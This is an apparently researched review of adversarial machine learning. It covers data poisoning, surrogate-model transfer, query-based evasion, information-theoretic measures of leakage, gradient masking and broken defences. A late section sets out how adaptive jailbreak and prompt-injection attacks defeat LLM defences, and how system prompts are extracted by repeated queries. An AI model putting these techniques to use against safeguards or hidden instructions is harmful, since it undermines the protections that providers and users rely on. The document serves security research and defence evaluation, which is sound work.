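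The attacker wants to flood one route through the network without setting off the alarm. During the week when the detector collects its training data, he adds junk traffic, called chaff, to the same route, so that big swings there become part of the normal pattern. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, evaluated this kind of poisoning and developed a defence against it. They compared three attackers:

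- The uninformed attacker adds chaff at random.
- The locally informed attacker can see the current traffic on the link where his chaff enters the network.
- The globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including all future traffic.

In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, an earlier summary of the work by Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), the uninformed attacker adds either no chaff or a fixed amount in each interval, with equal probability. The locally informed attacker adds more chaff when the link is already unusually busy.

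Timing matters because PCA favours the directions in which traffic varies most. If y is the existing traffic and c is the chaff, then

Var(y + c) = Var(y) + Var(c) + 2 Cov(y, c).

Random chaff is uncorrelated with the existing traffic, so the last term is about zero. If the traffic has a standard deviation of 10 and the chaff has one of 5, random chaff raises the variance from 100 to 125. Chaff that rises and falls exactly with the traffic raises it to 225, an increase five times as large. The attacker can get most of this benefit by watching just one link.

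Without poisoning, 3.67% of the simulated floods escaped detection. When the chaff increased average traffic by 10%, the locally informed attacker escaped detection 28% of the time and the globally informed attacker 38%. The uninformed attacker gained the least. Seeing a single link therefore provided about 70% of the improvement that complete knowledge of the network did, and no real attacker could have complete knowledge.

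The locally informed attacker can make up that difference by poisoning gradually over several weeks. In the 2008 summary, such an attacker who increased the poisoning by 5% a week had a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks. The globally informed attacker had a lower chance after one week, but the comparison is rough because the figures come from different versions of the study.

An attacker who had a copy of the trained detector might not have needed to poison its training data. Even with clean data, the detector was very weak on two of the network's 144 routes, both between Chicago and Los Angeles, and the attacker could have used the copy to calculate which two. This would have helped him only if he was willing to flood one of those two.

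### Attacking a copy of the model

Both studies varied what the attacker knew about the data. An attacker who doesn't know the model's parameters can often use a surrogate model instead, as the researchers who attacked Proofpoint's email filter did. The attacker collects inputs similar to those the target handles, labels them independently or by querying the target, and trains the surrogate on them. The attacker then prepares an attack against the surrogate and uses it on the target. The surrogate need not be the same type of model as the target.

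Keeping features and algorithms secret doesn't necessarily stop an attacker. Huang and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to approximate specially selected features with simpler ones. They also note that a secret random starting point helps little if many starting points lead to the same decisions.

An attacker can also use a surrogate for the training data in a poisoning attack. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* assumes that the attacker knows the learner's training data, so its results describe the worst case. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is generally unrealistic, but a real attacker could instead use another training set drawn from the same distribution.

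### Why attacks on a copy transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues explained when this works in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2019). At any input, a model has a gradient: the direction in which a small change increases its error fastest. The length of the gradient shows how fast. An attacker who knows the target follows its gradient, and an attacker with a surrogate follows the surrogate's. For a small change of size ε, the second attacker increases the target's error by about

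ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ,

where g is the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. For the attacker who knows the target, the angle is zero and the cosine is 1. The cosine is therefore the share of the full effect that survives the transfer.

The logistic regression model from the extraction example had weights of 2 and −1. If an attacker trains a surrogate on his own data and gets weights of 1.5 and −1, the first weight is wrong by a quarter, but the cosine between the surrogate's weight vector and the true one is 0.99, so the attack loses less than 1% of its effect. If he gets weights of 1 and 1, with the wrong sign on the second, the cosine falls to 0.32 and the attack loses about two-thirds of its effect.

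When g is long, small changes affect the model strongly, which makes it easy to mislead even if its parameters are hidden. Demontis and colleagues also found that simpler surrogates tend to be better for evasion because their gradients are more stable. For poisoning, the best surrogates were about as complex as the target, so information about how the owner trained the model can be more useful for poisoning than for evasion.

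### Perfect and limited knowledge compared

*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) includes an early direct comparison of attackers with perfect and limited knowledge. The attacker tried to get malicious PDF files past a detector that counted certain keywords. He could add keywords but not remove any, since removing them might break the file. With perfect knowledge, he had the trained detector. With limited knowledge, he knew the features and the type of model, but had to train a surrogate on a small sample of his own. Even with limited knowledge, he could evade common types of classifier with high probability.

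Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues gave their attacker less information in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017). The target was a classifier of handwritten digits hosted by the company MetaMind. The attacker used no knowledge of its architecture or parameters and saw only the labels it returned. After 6,400 queries, the researchers had a surrogate model, and 84% of the images they altered to mislead the surrogate also misled the target.

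Transfer is less reliable when the attacker wants a specific mistake. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2017), Liu, Chen and colleagues altered photographs to mislead large image classifiers. Images designed to cause any wrong answer transferred easily between models, but those designed to cause a particular wrong answer rarely did so on another model, though preparing them on several surrogates at once helped. Knowing the target's real parameters therefore helps an attacker much more when they want a specific mistake than when any mistake will do.

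### When partial knowledge is enough

An almost correct cipher key is useless, but an almost correct surrogate can be nearly as good as the original. The attacker still has to get that far. In a model with 10,000 features, a randomly chosen direction typically has a cosine of about 0.01 with the best one, so an attacker who guesses needs a change roughly 100 times as large as one who knows the parameters. A surrogate with a cosine of 0.5 reduces this to twice as large. Stealing the exact parameters would then save him only the remaining factor of two. (This calculation assumes that the model responds roughly linearly, which may not be true for large changes.)

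The traffic study has a similar pattern: an attacker who sees one link gets most of the benefit of seeing them all. The dictionary attack does not, because a general word list lacks the words that matter most. A filter's token scores are therefore a weaker secret than the names of a company's customers or the wording of its contracts, which are harder to guess and which a competitor would need to block a particular bid.

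## How can an attacker's information be measured?

Researchers could compare attackers in the poisoning experiments on spam and network traffic because they had decided in advance what each attacker knew. Someone assessing a new system has to describe the attacker's knowledge first, preferably with a number. Researchers have listed the parts of the system the attacker knows, counted the attacker's queries, and measured the attacker's information in bits. Each method is more precise than the one before, but even an exact number of bits doesn't measure how much harm the attacker can do with that information.

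### Listing what the attacker knows

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, complained that "black-box" had come to mean different things in different papers. One published black-box attacker knew every feature the target used, while another had only the raw data. Their own scheme, FAIL, describes an attacker along four dimensions:

- Features: which of the target's features the attacker can read.
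- Algorithm: which learning algorithm the attacker uses to prepare the attack. It may differ from the target's. Whether the parameters are secret also belongs here.
- Instances: which labelled training examples the attacker has.
- Leverage: which features the attacker can change.

Leverage is a form of control, not knowledge. The query budget is a separate item, which they class as a constraint on the attack.

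Such a list suits a target like a commercial malware detector. Its maker may use a published architecture and train it on private data from customers' computers. The detector may also combine features that anyone can compute, such as the system calls a program makes, with secret ones, such as the program's reputation score. An attacker might then know the algorithm, half the features and none of the training data.

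Suciu and colleagues turned the dimensions into a questionnaire. On the instances dimension, they ask whether the attacker knows all or part of the training set, and whether the examples he has are enough to train a good classifier. They may be enough even if none of them come from the target's own data. Suciu and colleagues used similar questions to find unstated assumptions in earlier papers. For example, the defence that tests each new email's effect on SpamBayes assumes that the training set is secret, but its inventors had not evaluated it against attackers who know a lot about other parts of the system.

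A list like this doesn't show how much each item matters. An attacker who knows half of the features may not know the important ones. The number of features he knows is a poor guide to how useful his knowledge is, as the short Usenet list in the dictionary attack showed.

FAIL also has no separate category for what the system reveals in use. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026; short for "systematisation of knowledge") reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, the extra information some services give about why a model made a decision. A service might return the gradient with each prediction to show which features affected it most. A linear model's gradient is its list of weights, so one query reveals them all. This attacker can learn far more than "black-box" suggests, but "white-box" would wrongly imply that he started with the parameters. The review therefore describes an attack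 by six items: the goal, knowledge of the model, the prediction output, how the attacker obtains explanations, any other data he has, and the query budget, including whether he can adapt his queries as he goes.

How the attacker obtains explanations matters because a company can't always stop him by switching them off. He may be able to work them out from ordinary predictions, or get a report the service wrote for another customer. He may have access to the training process, or the company may have published a simplified copy of its model as a general explanation.

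### Counting queries

Counting queries puts a number on the effort that a secret costs the attacker.

Lowd and Meek introduced a precise version of this in 2005. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, restate it and extend it. The attacker has a message he would most like to send, which the filter blocks, and knows of some other message that gets through. Every change to his preferred message has a cost to him. The minimal adversarial cost, MAC, is the lowest cost at which any message gets through. He will settle for a message that gets through at a cost of at most

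(1 + ε) · MAC,

so with ε = 0.1 he accepts anything within 10% of the cheapest. The measure is the number of queries he needs to be sure of finding such a message. For linear classifiers, Lowd and Meek did this by estimating the weights, which amounts to reconstructing the classifier.

The search methods mentioned earlier, which skip the reconstruction, come from Nelson and colleagues. Suppose the cost is the sum of the changes to the individual features, and the blocked messages form a convex set, meaning that anything on a straight line between two blocked messages is also blocked. The messages that cost at most C then form a diamond around the preferred one. With D features, the diamond has 2D corners, at each of which the attacker has spent his whole budget on raising or lowering a single feature. If the filter blocks every corner, convexity means that it also blocks everything inside,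 so he will have to spend more than C. If one corner gets through, he has found a message that costs C. He can therefore test any budget with at most 2D queries and narrow down the lowest cost by binary search. If he starts out knowing that it lies between C₁ and C₂, the search takes

L = log₂( log₂(C₂/C₁) / log₂(1 + ε) ) rounds, rounded up.

In a hypothetical example, a filter has D = 100 features, the lowest evasion cost lies between 1 and 1,024, and the attacker accepts any cost within 10% of the lowest. The search takes L = 7 rounds of at most 200 queries each, so at most 1,400 queries in total. A better version of the method needs on the order of L + √L · D queries, and no method can guarantee success with fewer than the larger of D and L, which here is 100. After the search, the attacker still doesn't know where most of the filter's boundary lies. Finding the whole boundary of a general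 convex set can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with D, so a designer who judged the filter's security by the difficulty of copying it would greatly overestimate that security.

The number of queries also depends on how the attacker measures cost. If he uses straight-line distance instead of adding up the changes, getting close to the minimum cost can take exponentially many queries, even though the filter and its secrets are the same. Huang and colleagues point out that a real spammer doesn't need to get close to the minimum and can stop at the first message whose cost is low enough. They suggest measuring instead how far an attacker can reduce his cost with a fixed number of queries, and what each query is worth to him.

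Another weakness is that a query count treats all answers as equal. Oksuz and colleagues object that "one query" isn't a consistent unit. In an experiment they review, Milli and colleagues copied a classifier of handwritten digits. The copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 queries that returned labels. But the 10 gradients contained more data than the 1,000 labels. Each gradient has one number for each of an image's 784 pixels, so the attacker received 7,840 numbers in total.

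### Queries that get flagged

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr argued in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2024) that the total number of queries is the wrong cost for a system that looks for bad content. When the system recognises a query as bad, it may slow the user down or suspend the account, so that query should count for more. In simple terms,

cost = (queries that pass) × a + (queries that get flagged) × b,

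with b much larger than a. They found that existing attacks sent many bad queries, and designed new ones that sent fewer, though often at the price of more queries overall.

The diamond search performs very poorly by this standard. In its basic form, the attacker ends each round as soon as a message gets through, so at most one query per round passes the filter. In the example above, at most 7 of up to 1,400 queries would pass, and the blocked messages are all slight variations on the same advertisement. If the provider closes an account after ten blocked messages, the attacker might need about 140 accounts. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker searching this way would be easy to spot, but ignored the problem because they wanted to study the best possible attack. They were right to do so if the provider never acts on what it blocks. The value of b therefore depends on what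 the provider does with flagged accounts, and has little to do with what the attacker knows about the model.

### Entropy, mutual information and min-entropy leakage

Information theory deals with unequal answers by measuring how much each one reduces the attacker's uncertainty. Let T be the secret and p(t) the probability, from the attacker's point of view, that it has the value t. Its entropy is

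H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t).

A secret that is equally likely to be any of 2^20 values (about a million) has an entropy of 20 bits. If the attacker observes an output Z, the mutual information is the average reduction in his uncertainty:

I(Z;T) = H(T) − H(T|Z),

where H(T|Z) is the entropy that remains, on average, once he has seen Z. An answer that can only be yes or no gives him at most 1 bit.

Mutual information is an average, and a defender may care more about the chance that the attacker simply guesses the secret. Geoffrey Smith proposed a measure for this in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009). Before any observation, the best single guess is right with probability V(T) = max p(t). After an observation, it is right with probability V(T|Z) = Σ max p(z,t), which takes the most likely secret for each output z and adds up the probabilities. The min-entropy leakage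 is

log₂( V(T|Z) / V(T) ),

so each bit doubles the attacker's chance of a correct guess.

For the 20-bit secret, that chance starts at 2^−20. Ten yes/no answers can form at most 2^10 different sequences, and the attacker can make only one best guess for each. At most 2^10 of the 2^20 possible secrets can therefore lead to a correct guess, which limits his chance to 2^−10, or 1 in 1,024, whatever questions he chooses. He reaches this limit only if each answer halves the remaining possibilities. A password prompt tests only one possibility at a time, so ten attempts and a final guess cover 11 possibilities and give him a chance of about 1 in 95,000.

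The two measures can give very different results. Suppose one faulty program prints the whole secret if the secret's last four bits are zero and prints nothing otherwise, while another always prints the secret's last two bits.

| Program | Mutual information | Min-entropy leakage | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints the whole secret one time in 16 | 1.3 bits | 16 bits | about 1 in 16 |
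| Always prints two bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1 in 262,144 |

The program that prints the whole secret one time in 16 is the safer of the two when measured by mutual information, but anyone guarding a password would choose the other one. Mutual information is a suitable measure when an attacker builds up knowledge from many small observations, as in most model extraction.

### Labels, scores and full probabilities

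The same counting argument limits what each kind of interface can reveal. For a classifier with ten classes that gives probabilities to four decimal places:

| What the interface returns | Number of possible answers | Most it can leak per query |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 10 | 3.3 bits |
| Label and its probability | about 90,000 | 16.5 bits |
| All ten probabilities | about 3 × 10^30 | 101 bits |

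Rounding the ten probabilities to two decimal places lowers the last limit from 101 bits to 42. Rounding doesn't change the label, which is why Tramèr and colleagues could still extract small models from labels alone.

Most answers leak far less information than these limits allow, because the attacker can predict the answer. He learns almost nothing when the classifier labels an obvious picture of a cat as a cat, but he learns more from inputs near the decision boundary, where he can't tell in advance which label he will get.

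The limits can also be far below what a real attack needs. The small networks that Ito and colleagues extracted had about 14,000 parameters, or roughly 900,000 bits at 64 bits each. Even at one bit per label, 900,000 labels could encode all the parameters, but the more efficient of the attacks took about 5 billion queries, more than 5,000 times as many. A provider who set a query limit by counting bits would be protected even against methods that nobody has invented yet, but would turn away customers long before any known method could do harm.

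### How watermarking measured the leakage of a key

Designers of digital image watermarks faced this problem with a real key. The owner of an image adds a faint pattern determined by the key, and a detector later checks for the pattern. Quiring, Arp and Rieck point out in *Forgotten Siblings* that the detector is a classifier that sorts images into marked and unmarked. Removing the mark with as little change as possible is the same mathematical problem as evading a classifier. Estimating the pattern corresponds to model extraction, and is worse for the owner than removal because the attacker can then also forge the mark on other images.

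Cayre, Fontaine and Furon, in *Watermarking Security: Theory and Practice* (2005), treated every marked image that the owner publishes as an observation that leaks information about the key. They measured the leakage with mutual information and with Fisher information, and defined the security level as the number of observations an attacker needs to estimate the key. The Fisher information J of one observation measures how strongly it depends on the unknown value. With N independent observations, the variance of any unbiased estimate is at least

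1 / (N · J).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an owner adds the same pattern to every image, making each pixel one unit brighter or darker. A pixel's natural brightness follows a bell curve around a known average, with a standard deviation of 50 from one image to the next, so each image gives J = 1/2,500. If an attacker averages 2,500 images, the typical error at each pixel is one unit, as large as the mark itself, but he can still tell brighter from darker at about 84% of the pixels. With 250,000 images, the error falls to a tenth of a unit, and he can read almost the whole pattern. If he has the unmarked original of a single image, he can subtract it and read the pattern at once. Cayre and his co-authors therefore calculated separate security levels for attackers who see only marked content, who also know the hidden messages, or who have the originals.

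Calculating J was possible because the designer chose both the key and how it enters the image. Quiring and colleagues note that a watermark designer is freer to draw the detector's boundary, whereas a learned classifier's boundary has to fit its training data. This makes the attacker's uncertainty about a trained model hard to calculate, and nobody knows how to work out how much entropy the model's parameters still have for an attacker with similar data.

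### Bits per query for language models

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, applied this approach to language models. In their account, Z is everything the service returns: the reply and, if the service shows them, the model's written reasoning and the scores behind its choice of words. T is what the attacker is after, such as a hidden system prompt. If he is willing to fail with probability ε, their main result is that he needs at least

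N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I(Z;T)

queries. Halving the leakage would then double the number of queries.

As a general rule, this is wrong. If T is a single yes/no fact and the reply states it plainly, the leakage is 1 bit and one query is enough, yet for ε = 0.001 the formula demands ten. The logarithm makes sense when replies are noisy and the attacker has to keep collecting evidence until he is sure. For a secret with K equally likely values, the paper also gives a safer version, based on a standard result called Fano's inequality:

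N ≥ ((1 − ε) · log₂ K − 1) / I(Z;T).

To recover the 20-bit secret with a 1% chance of failure, an attacker needs at least 19 queries if the interface leaks 1 bit per query, and at least 188 if it leaks a tenth of a bit. If the attacker can choose his queries as he goes, the leakage per query, I, has to be the most that any single query can leak, because an average over ordinary customers' queries would be too low.

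Kaneko and Baldwin tested the relation on seven models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and several open models. They tried to extract system prompts, obtain harmful answers, and recover text that they had made the model forget. They varied what the attacker could see, estimated the leakage with trained neural networks, and counted queries up to 2,000. If queries are inversely proportional to leakage, a graph of the two on logarithmic scales has a slope of −1.

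The slopes were between −0.97 and −1.03 for attacks that adapted to the replies, and between −0.32 and +0.26 for attacks that only tried one paraphrase after another. According to the text, none of the adaptive slopes differed significantly from −1, although the table lists a p-value of 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1. One such value among so many tests is not concerning. Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the reply, a hundred when they also saw the scores, and a few dozen when they saw the reasoning. Elsewhere the paper puts the total reduction in queries at about tenfold, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

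These results are more convincing as an observed pattern than as a test of the theorem. For harmful answers, T is whether the attack succeeded, which changes with each prompt and isn't a fixed secret inside the model. A limit on how quickly an attacker can tell whether a prompt worked doesn't limit how quickly he can find one that works. The leakage estimates are also designed to err low, so a provider who uses them in the formula may overestimate how many queries an attacker needs.

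### Bits that help and bits that don't

Two attackers can have the same mutual information with a model's weights even if one can attack the model far more effectively. Suppose a linear model has 10,000 weights, normally distributed around zero and stored with 64 bits each. An attacker who learns only the sign of each weight has 10,000 bits, less than 2% of the total. If he changes every feature by the same amount in the direction of its weight's sign, the cosine between his change and the best possible one is about 0.80, so he gets 80% of the full effect. Another attacker who learns only the last binary digit of each weight also has 10,000 bits, but his attack is no better than if he knew nothing.

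Real attacks show similar differences. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate use for the millions of numbers in the layers they recovered, while knowing one fact was enough to defeat Cylance's antivirus software.

A defender can narrow the gap by choosing a better T. T could be the direction in which the attacker should change his input, or the words in the mail a company receives, rather than the weights. The bits then measure useful information, but only for an attacker who wants that particular thing, which the defender has to anticipate.

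Oksuz and colleagues measure the value of information by what it does for an attack:

Δ = M(with the information) − M(without it).

Here M is whatever success metric suits the attack, and the attacker's other knowledge and query budget stay the same. This is the most direct measure, but researchers often change several things at once. In one study that the review discusses, an attack that used explanations to work out which records were in a model's training data did much better than older attacks. A version without explanations also improved a great deal, because part of the gain came from the new way of querying the model.

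Δ also depends on how well the attack uses the information available to it. In Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments, the attacks that only paraphrased did equally well with and without the model's scores because they did not use them. A provider who tested only those attacks would have concluded that the scores were safe to publish, even though the scores reduced the number of queries the adaptive attacks needed by about 90%.

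## Why did defences that relied on an uninformed attacker fail?

Designers of a defence usually report how well it resists known attacks. The results can look excellent if those attacks are older than the defence and were not adapted to it. An attacker who studies the defence first can often beat it with a small change to a familiar method. Since 2017, researchers have shown this for dozens of published defences. Most were meant to stop adversarial examples, which are inputs (usually images) altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them.

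### Hiding the slope an attack follows

An attacker who has the model usually makes an adversarial example by following its gradient. He changes the image a little in that direction, recalculates the gradient, and repeats, keeping the total change within a limit. Gradient masking leaves him without a useful gradient. The model's errors are still there, but he can't find them with the usual attack.

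In a hypothetical example, a model calculates 2x₁ − x₂ from two features and outputs "cat" if the result is above 0.75 and "dog" otherwise. The input (0.62, 0.51) gives 0.73, so the output is "dog". An attacker may change each feature by up to 0.04. The gradient is (2, −1), so the attacker raises the first feature and lowers the second, which makes the input (0.66, 0.47). The result is now 0.85, and the model outputs "cat".

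The defender now rounds each feature to one decimal place before the model uses it. The original input becomes (0.6, 0.5), which gives 0.7, still "dog". A tiny change to either feature disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and the attack never changes the input. A tester who tried only this attack would record a perfect defence. But the earlier altered input, (0.66, 0.47), still fools the model, because it rounds to (0.7, 0.5), which gives 0.9. An attacker who knows about the rounding can find this input by calculating the gradient as if the rounding weren't there.

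Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked real defences by running the whole model to get its answer, but replacing the step that spoiled the gradient with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. One target was thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.67 both become 1111110000. Its inventors reported 50% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs when an attacker could change each pixel by about 3% of its range. The attack reduced that to 0%. Other defences spoil the gradient by adding randomness, or by running the input through so many steps that the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes.

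Gradient masking can produce an odd result, in which an attacker who has the whole model fails and one who has only a surrogate succeeds, because the surrogate's gradient is intact. Athalye and colleagues list this as a warning sign, along with three others:

- One large step works better than many small ones.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- The attack still fails when it may change the image without limit.

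With the last sign, simple arithmetic can expose a false claim. If pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and the attacker may change each by 0.5, he can turn every image into the same plain grey square. With ten equally common classes, no model can then be right more than 10% of the time. Yet *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes a defence, accepted at a leading security conference, whose designers claimed over 60% accuracy on handwritten digits under those conditions. Carlini changed one line of their test code, and the accuracy fell to 0%. The designers then added a component that rounds the pixels, and he broke that version with one more line, which used a smooth approximation of the rounding. He broke a third version the same way.

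### Ten detectors and three attackers

Some designers tried to detect adversarial images instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors against three attackers:

- The zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that there is a detector.
- The limited-knowledge attacker knows which method the defender uses and how he trained it, but has neither the finished detector nor its exact training data.
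- The perfect-knowledge attacker has everything, including the detector's parameters.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed even against the zero-knowledge attacker, who used a stronger general-purpose attack than some of the designers had tried. All ten failed against the perfect-knowledge attacker. Five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Carlini and Wagner report that attackers with limited knowledge also succeeded, because attacks prepared on a surrogate worked against the real target.

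Their test of a detector built by Grosse and colleagues shows where the original evaluation went wrong. Grosse's group had retrained a handwritten-digit classifier with an eleventh class, "adversarial", using examples prepared against the original classifier. The retrained model caught 98.5% of the images that the zero-knowledge attacker prepared against the original classifier. The perfect-knowledge attacker ran the same attack on the retrained model, so "adversarial" became one more answer to avoid. He succeeded every time, and his images needed only about 10% more distortion. The model had learned to recognise the images that one attack produces against one classifier, not adversarial images in general.

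An attacker who knows about a detector still has to find a single quantity to optimise that captures fooling both the classifier and the detector. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious choice often made a detector look far stronger than it was, so a tester can know everything about a defence and still underestimate how easy it is to beat.

### Full knowledge, badly used

By 2018, many designers claimed that their defences worked against white-box attackers. Athalye and colleagues examined nine such defences from that year's ICLR, a major machine learning conference. They gave the attacker the architecture, the weights and the details of the defence, but not the random numbers that some defences draw for each input. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients, and their attacks beat six of these completely and one partly.

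The other two defences lived up to their designers' claims. Both used adversarial training, in which the defender makes adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. The better one achieved a modest 47% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs, under the same limit that reduced thermometer encoding to 0%.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then tested thirteen newer defences whose designers all claimed white-box robustness. By then, nearly all designers tried adaptive attacks on their own defences, up from almost none in 2017 and a third in 2018. All thirteen defences still failed, and most added no robustness.

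These designers assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the defence, but their tests did not make good use of that knowledge. Some reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had the attack maximise a quantity that could be large even when the model gave the right answer. One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so predictions change abruptly when the image changes slightly. Its designers intended this to hide the gradient, although the 2018 study had shown that hiding the gradient does not remove the model's errors.

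The attacks that worked were simpler than those in the original papers and needed no new techniques, but no single attack worked on all thirteen defences. Designers therefore can't rely on a standard test. Each has to work out how to defeat their own defence, even though they want it to succeed.

Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas and published every result, so they didn't select the failures, but the sample isn't random. Carlini also helped write the 2017 and 2018 studies, so much of this record comes from one circle of researchers. Others can still check it because the attack code is public. The designers of twelve of the thirteen defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining group did not reply.

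### The same pattern in language models

Defences for language models address two main threats. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to do something its maker has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document or email the model will read, so that it acts against its own user. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original tests. Those tests had mainly used fixed lists of old attacks, or general attack programs not adapted to the defence. In the new tests, attackers had access to the whole model, its outputs with scores, or its outputs alone, depending on the experiment.

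| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% for three of them, 71% for PIGuard |
| A check the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 76% to 95% for MELON |

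For comparison, a fixed set of attacks had succeeded against MetaSecAlign only 2% of the time. The rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, and did not measure how much effort it took. In the tests of detectors, the automated attacker also saw the detector's score and verdict after each attempt, which a real service does not have to reveal. But human attackers succeeded with limited information and feedback. In a competition with more than 500 participants, at least one person succeeded in every scenario the researchers chose for comparison, while the automated attack succeeded in 69% of them.

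The MELON defence runs the model a second time with a hidden substitute task in place of the user's request, and looks for actions that occur in both runs. An attacker who knew nothing about this succeeded 76% of the time, and one who had the published paper and the code succeeded 95% of the time. Knowing how the defence worked raised the success rate by 19 percentage points, but the larger problem was that MELON let through about three-quarters of attacks even without that knowledge.

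### The AI-Guardian dispute

AI-Guardian, a defence for image classifiers published at IEEE S&P in 2023, relied much more heavily on a secret. It protects the classifier with a backdoor, a technique more often used in attacks. A backdoor is behaviour that is trained into a network and appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger.

Their service stamps a secret pattern on every image it receives:

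t(x) = M·x + (1 − M)·Z.

The stamp keeps the pixels of the image x selected by the mask M and replaces the others with the pattern Z. The network f is trained to give stamped images different labels according to a secret list P, so it might label a stamped 3 as a 7. The service then uses the list to convert the 7 back to a 3. The stamp usually overrides an attacker's changes if he prepared them without knowing about it.

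In *AI-Guardian*, a poster summarising their work, Zhu, Zhang and Chen (2024) report that their defence cut the average success rate of attacks from 97.3% to 3.2%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 0.9%. They also report that existing methods for detecting backdoors could not recover the trigger. They list two limitations, which are that the trigger has to stay secret and that the defence has no theoretical guarantee. In the original paper, they had argued that an attacker would need to hack the server to get the trigger.

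Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, got it without hacking anything. (GPT-4 wrote the code, following his instructions.) His attacker had the network f, could send images to the protected service, and saw the scores it returned. He did not know M, Z or P, and recovered them in three steps:

1. The mask. Changing a pixel that the stamp overwrites can't affect the scores. For digits of 28 × 28 pixels, the attacker sent a black image and then 784 others with one bright pixel each, and noted which pixels made no difference.
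2. The list. Training had made it unusually easy to push each digit towards its secret partner. The attacker tried every pair of digits on his own copy of f and took the easiest partner for each. This needed no queries to the service.
3. The pattern. With the mask and the list, he searched for the pattern that best reproduced the scores he had already collected.

Carlini trained 100 models with different secrets, and each step worked on all of them. After these steps, the attacker knows the whole system and can use a standard attack. On the designers' own models, he forced a wrong label of his choice in 92% of attempts, so the defence's robustness fell from a claimed 98% to 8%.

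Carlini had expected the defence to fail. Its designers reported that even an attacker who replaced the central 90% of an image would succeed less than 15% of the time, although that area contains almost everything that distinguishes one digit from another. The designers had also never tried to extract the secret by querying the model.

The designers accepted that the attack worked. But one of them, Shengzhi Zhang, told the technology news site The Register that the attack needed the scores, and that a real service often wouldn't reveal them, especially if its owner cared enough about security to use something like AI-Guardian.

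Zhang has a point. Carlini's first and third steps both use the scores. If the service returned only a label, brightening one pixel of a black image would almost never change that label, whether or not the stamp covered the pixel. Carlini also gave his attacker the network f, reasoning that the owner might publish it for unprotected use. A company that runs the model on its own server has little reason to publish it.

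However, Carlini says that he followed the threat model in the original paper. If so, Zhang's answer adds a secrecy assumption after the defence failed without it. Hiding scores also tends to slow extraction rather than prevent it, as the attacks on small cloud models showed. In an appendix, Carlini mentions another version of his attack that sent no queries to the service, so hiding the scores would not have stopped it. He says it worked well, though not as well as the version he published, but he doesn't give the figures, which would have been the best reply to Zhang.

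AI-Guardian's trigger fails both of the 2019 tests for a secret, because queries revealed it and replacing it means retraining the network to recognise a new one. Carlini's attack refutes the designers' published claim. It doesn't show how long AI-Guardian would last on a server that hides both the network and the scores. Zhu and colleagues would have to show that the defence holds up there, and so far they have only given reasons why an attack would be harder.

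### A bound on the worst case

The argument for always testing with full knowledge is short. Let S(K) be the highest success rate that any attack can reach when the attacker has knowledge K, with his powers and budget held fixed. An attacker can always ignore part of what he knows, so extra knowledge never hurts him:

S(partial) ≤ S(full).

If the best attack with full knowledge succeeds 5% of the time, no less informed attacker can do better, and the designer doesn't have to guess what will leak. Carlini and colleagues likewise conclude in their guide that robustness against white-box attackers implies robustness against black-box ones, but not the other way round. They see no justification for testing against an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner had included such an attacker in 2017 only to show that some detectors failed even then. They later regretted not explaining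 this, and asked others not to cite their paper to justify such tests.

But a test measures T, the success rate of the best attack the tester found, not S(full). T can't be higher than S(full), but it can easily be lower than S(partial) if an outsider with less information has a better idea. A low T is therefore a safe bound only if the tester tried hard enough, and the designers of the thirteen defences from 2020 had not. Only a mathematical proof gives a bound that doesn't depend on which attacks the tester thinks of. Athalye and colleagues left two defences out of their study because both had such proofs.

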